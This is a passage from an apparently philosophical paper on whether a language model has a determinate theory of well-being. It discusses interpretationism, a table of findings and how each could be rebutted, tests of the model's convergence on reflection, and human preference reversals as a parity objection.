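This standard gives a precise meaning to the claim that there is no pattern, but meeting it shows very little. A fairly poor theory can meet it if the record is long enough, and two incompatible theories can both meet it. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could find different real patterns in the same person's behavior, with no deeper fact about which one had found the person's true beliefs.

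Keeling and Street use an example that suggests a stricter test. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Anyone watching can predict the game by attributing beliefs and desires to the queen and the bard. But the observer can predict it more simply and reliably by attributing mental states only to the two players, who are pretending. Keeling and Street conclude that there are two minds in the game and not four. (They argue that the characters in conversations with language models are different and plausibly do have minds, if interpretationism is true.)

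A model may seem to follow hedonism when users are upset and a preference theory otherwise. If a preference theory plus a rule about comforting people in distress predicts all its advice equally well, a tester does not need to attribute hedonism to it too.

### What possible findings would support

The table lists five findings that someone might cite as evidence that there is no fact about a model's theory of well-being.

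| Finding | Claim it supports | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| No theory or mixture predicts the model's verdicts in held-out cases. | No pattern | A theory stated in advance predicts new verdicts better than a record of similar past requests does. |
| Different ways of asking give different answers. | Vague weights, if the answers disagree only about amounts. Separate contexts, if each way of asking gives its own stable ranking. | The difference has a single cause, such as a misread rating scale, and disappears when the tester removes it. |
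| Verdicts reverse after irrelevant changes, such as swapping the order of the options. | Vague weights, if the lives are nearly equal. No pattern, if they are very different. | Averaging over many wordings and orders gives a ranking that predicts new verdicts. |
| No internal variable moves the verdicts as a theory predicts. | Missing evidence, until researchers understand the whole mechanism. Indeterminacy, if they do and several theories still fit equally well. | Changing several variables together moves the verdicts as only one theory predicts. |
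| The model doesn't resolve its conflicting verdicts when it reflects on them. | Separate contexts, if it stands by each verdict in its own context. Indeterminacy, if it can settle on either theory equally easily. | It settles on the same theory from different starting points and applies it to new cases. |

Most of these findings support a weaker claim than indeterminacy. Indeterminacy is a claim about all possible evidence, so no single experiment can establish it. A tester would also need an argument that the rival theories agree on all possible evidence, like the proof that Uma's and Owen's credences always produce the same advice, though even that proof covers only their verdicts. Refuting indeterminacy can be much easier, because one new kind of evidence is enough if it favors one theory and survives the obvious checks.

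A failure to find an internal variable is especially easy to overinterpret. Apart from the reasons an ablation can fail, a model may respond reliably to pleasure without having a separate variable for it, just as a chess program can predictably move its queen early without having a line of code for doing so. Such a model would fail the causal standard as stated, but its verdicts would still follow a pattern.

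Testing for convergence requires more care because a tester can easily lead a model to an answer. Suppose a model still answers yes to the old poet's doctor and no to his biographer after the tester has specified what "better off" covers. The tester could show the model both answers in a new conversation, without revealing who received which, and ask it to revise either or both. She would repeat this 100 times, putting the yes first in half of the conversations, and then ask about new cases.

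If the model rejects the yes in 95 conversations and then also gives non-hedonist verdicts about new cases, there is at least a fact about what it would conclude on reflection. If it keeps whichever verdict it saw first, reflection has only revealed that the order of the verdicts is another irrelevant influence. If it splits evenly regardless of the order and defends each verdict equally well, that would be better evidence that neither verdict is more the model's own.

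Convergence can also be misleading, because reflection may create an opinion that the model didn't have before. A model that ends up defending a compromise, for example, may have learned that compromises sound wise. The tester should therefore check whether the conclusion predicts the model's verdicts in new conversations without the reflection. If it does, the reflection probably revealed something about how the model already judged lives. Otherwise, there may be one fact about the model's considered verdicts and another about its usual ones.

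### Whether people would fail the same tests

People also give inconsistent answers, and we don't usually conclude that they have no views about what is good for them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the best-known evidence of this inconsistency in 1971 by asking people about gambles. For example, one gamble might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people choose the first, which they will almost certainly win, but many of the same people ask for more money to sell the second.

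These people seem to prefer the first gamble when they choose and the second when they set prices. One explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. Slovic, Lichtenstein and others came to think that people often construct their preferences when asked, instead of looking up preferences they already have. If so, there may be no fact about which gamble a person preferred before anyone asked.

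A tester could run the same experiment on well-being by asking a model to choose between two lives and, in separate conversations, to rate each from 1 to 100. If the model chose the satisfied but unhappy Jenny over the happy but unsatisfied one, yet rated the happy Jenny higher, that would be a reversal like those in the gambling experiments. If people did the same, it would be odd to conclude from this that only the model lacked a theory of well-being.

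One response to this parity objection is to accept that many people have no determinate theory of well-being either, since most have never had to decide whether a joyless achievement is good for the person who achieves it. A person without such a theory can still have a definite preference for friendship over loneliness, and a model's verdicts can show the same preference.

The other response is to look for a difference between people and models. People's reversals with gambles are less disorderly than they seem. The two gambles in the example are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94, so a small shift in attention can reverse someone's preference. The reversals also go in a predictable direction. This pattern looks like vague weights plus a known bias, and it gives no reason to expect the same people to reverse a choice between winning $4 and losing $2. If models reversed their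 verdicts about very different lives when a tester swapped the order of the options, and people didn't, the parity objection would fail for that finding.

The objection is much stronger against the general argument for indeterminacy. Quine, Davidson and Kripke were writing about people, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as a problem for inferring human preferences. If their reasoning shows that models enact no particular theory of well-being, it shows the same about philosophers who have defended hedonism all their lives. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to think that charity, naturalness or internal evidence rules out more rival interpretations than the argument allows. The same constraints may also rule out rival interpretations of models.

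Reflection can also have less lasting effects on models than on people. People who say they have changed their minds usually still hold the new view the next day, but a model without memory of earlier conversations doesn't, so its ordinary advice would stay the same even if its answers always converged within a conversation. A fair comparison would give people and models the same descriptions of lives, ask both for choices and ratings, and count reversals separately for lives that are close in value and lives that are far apart.
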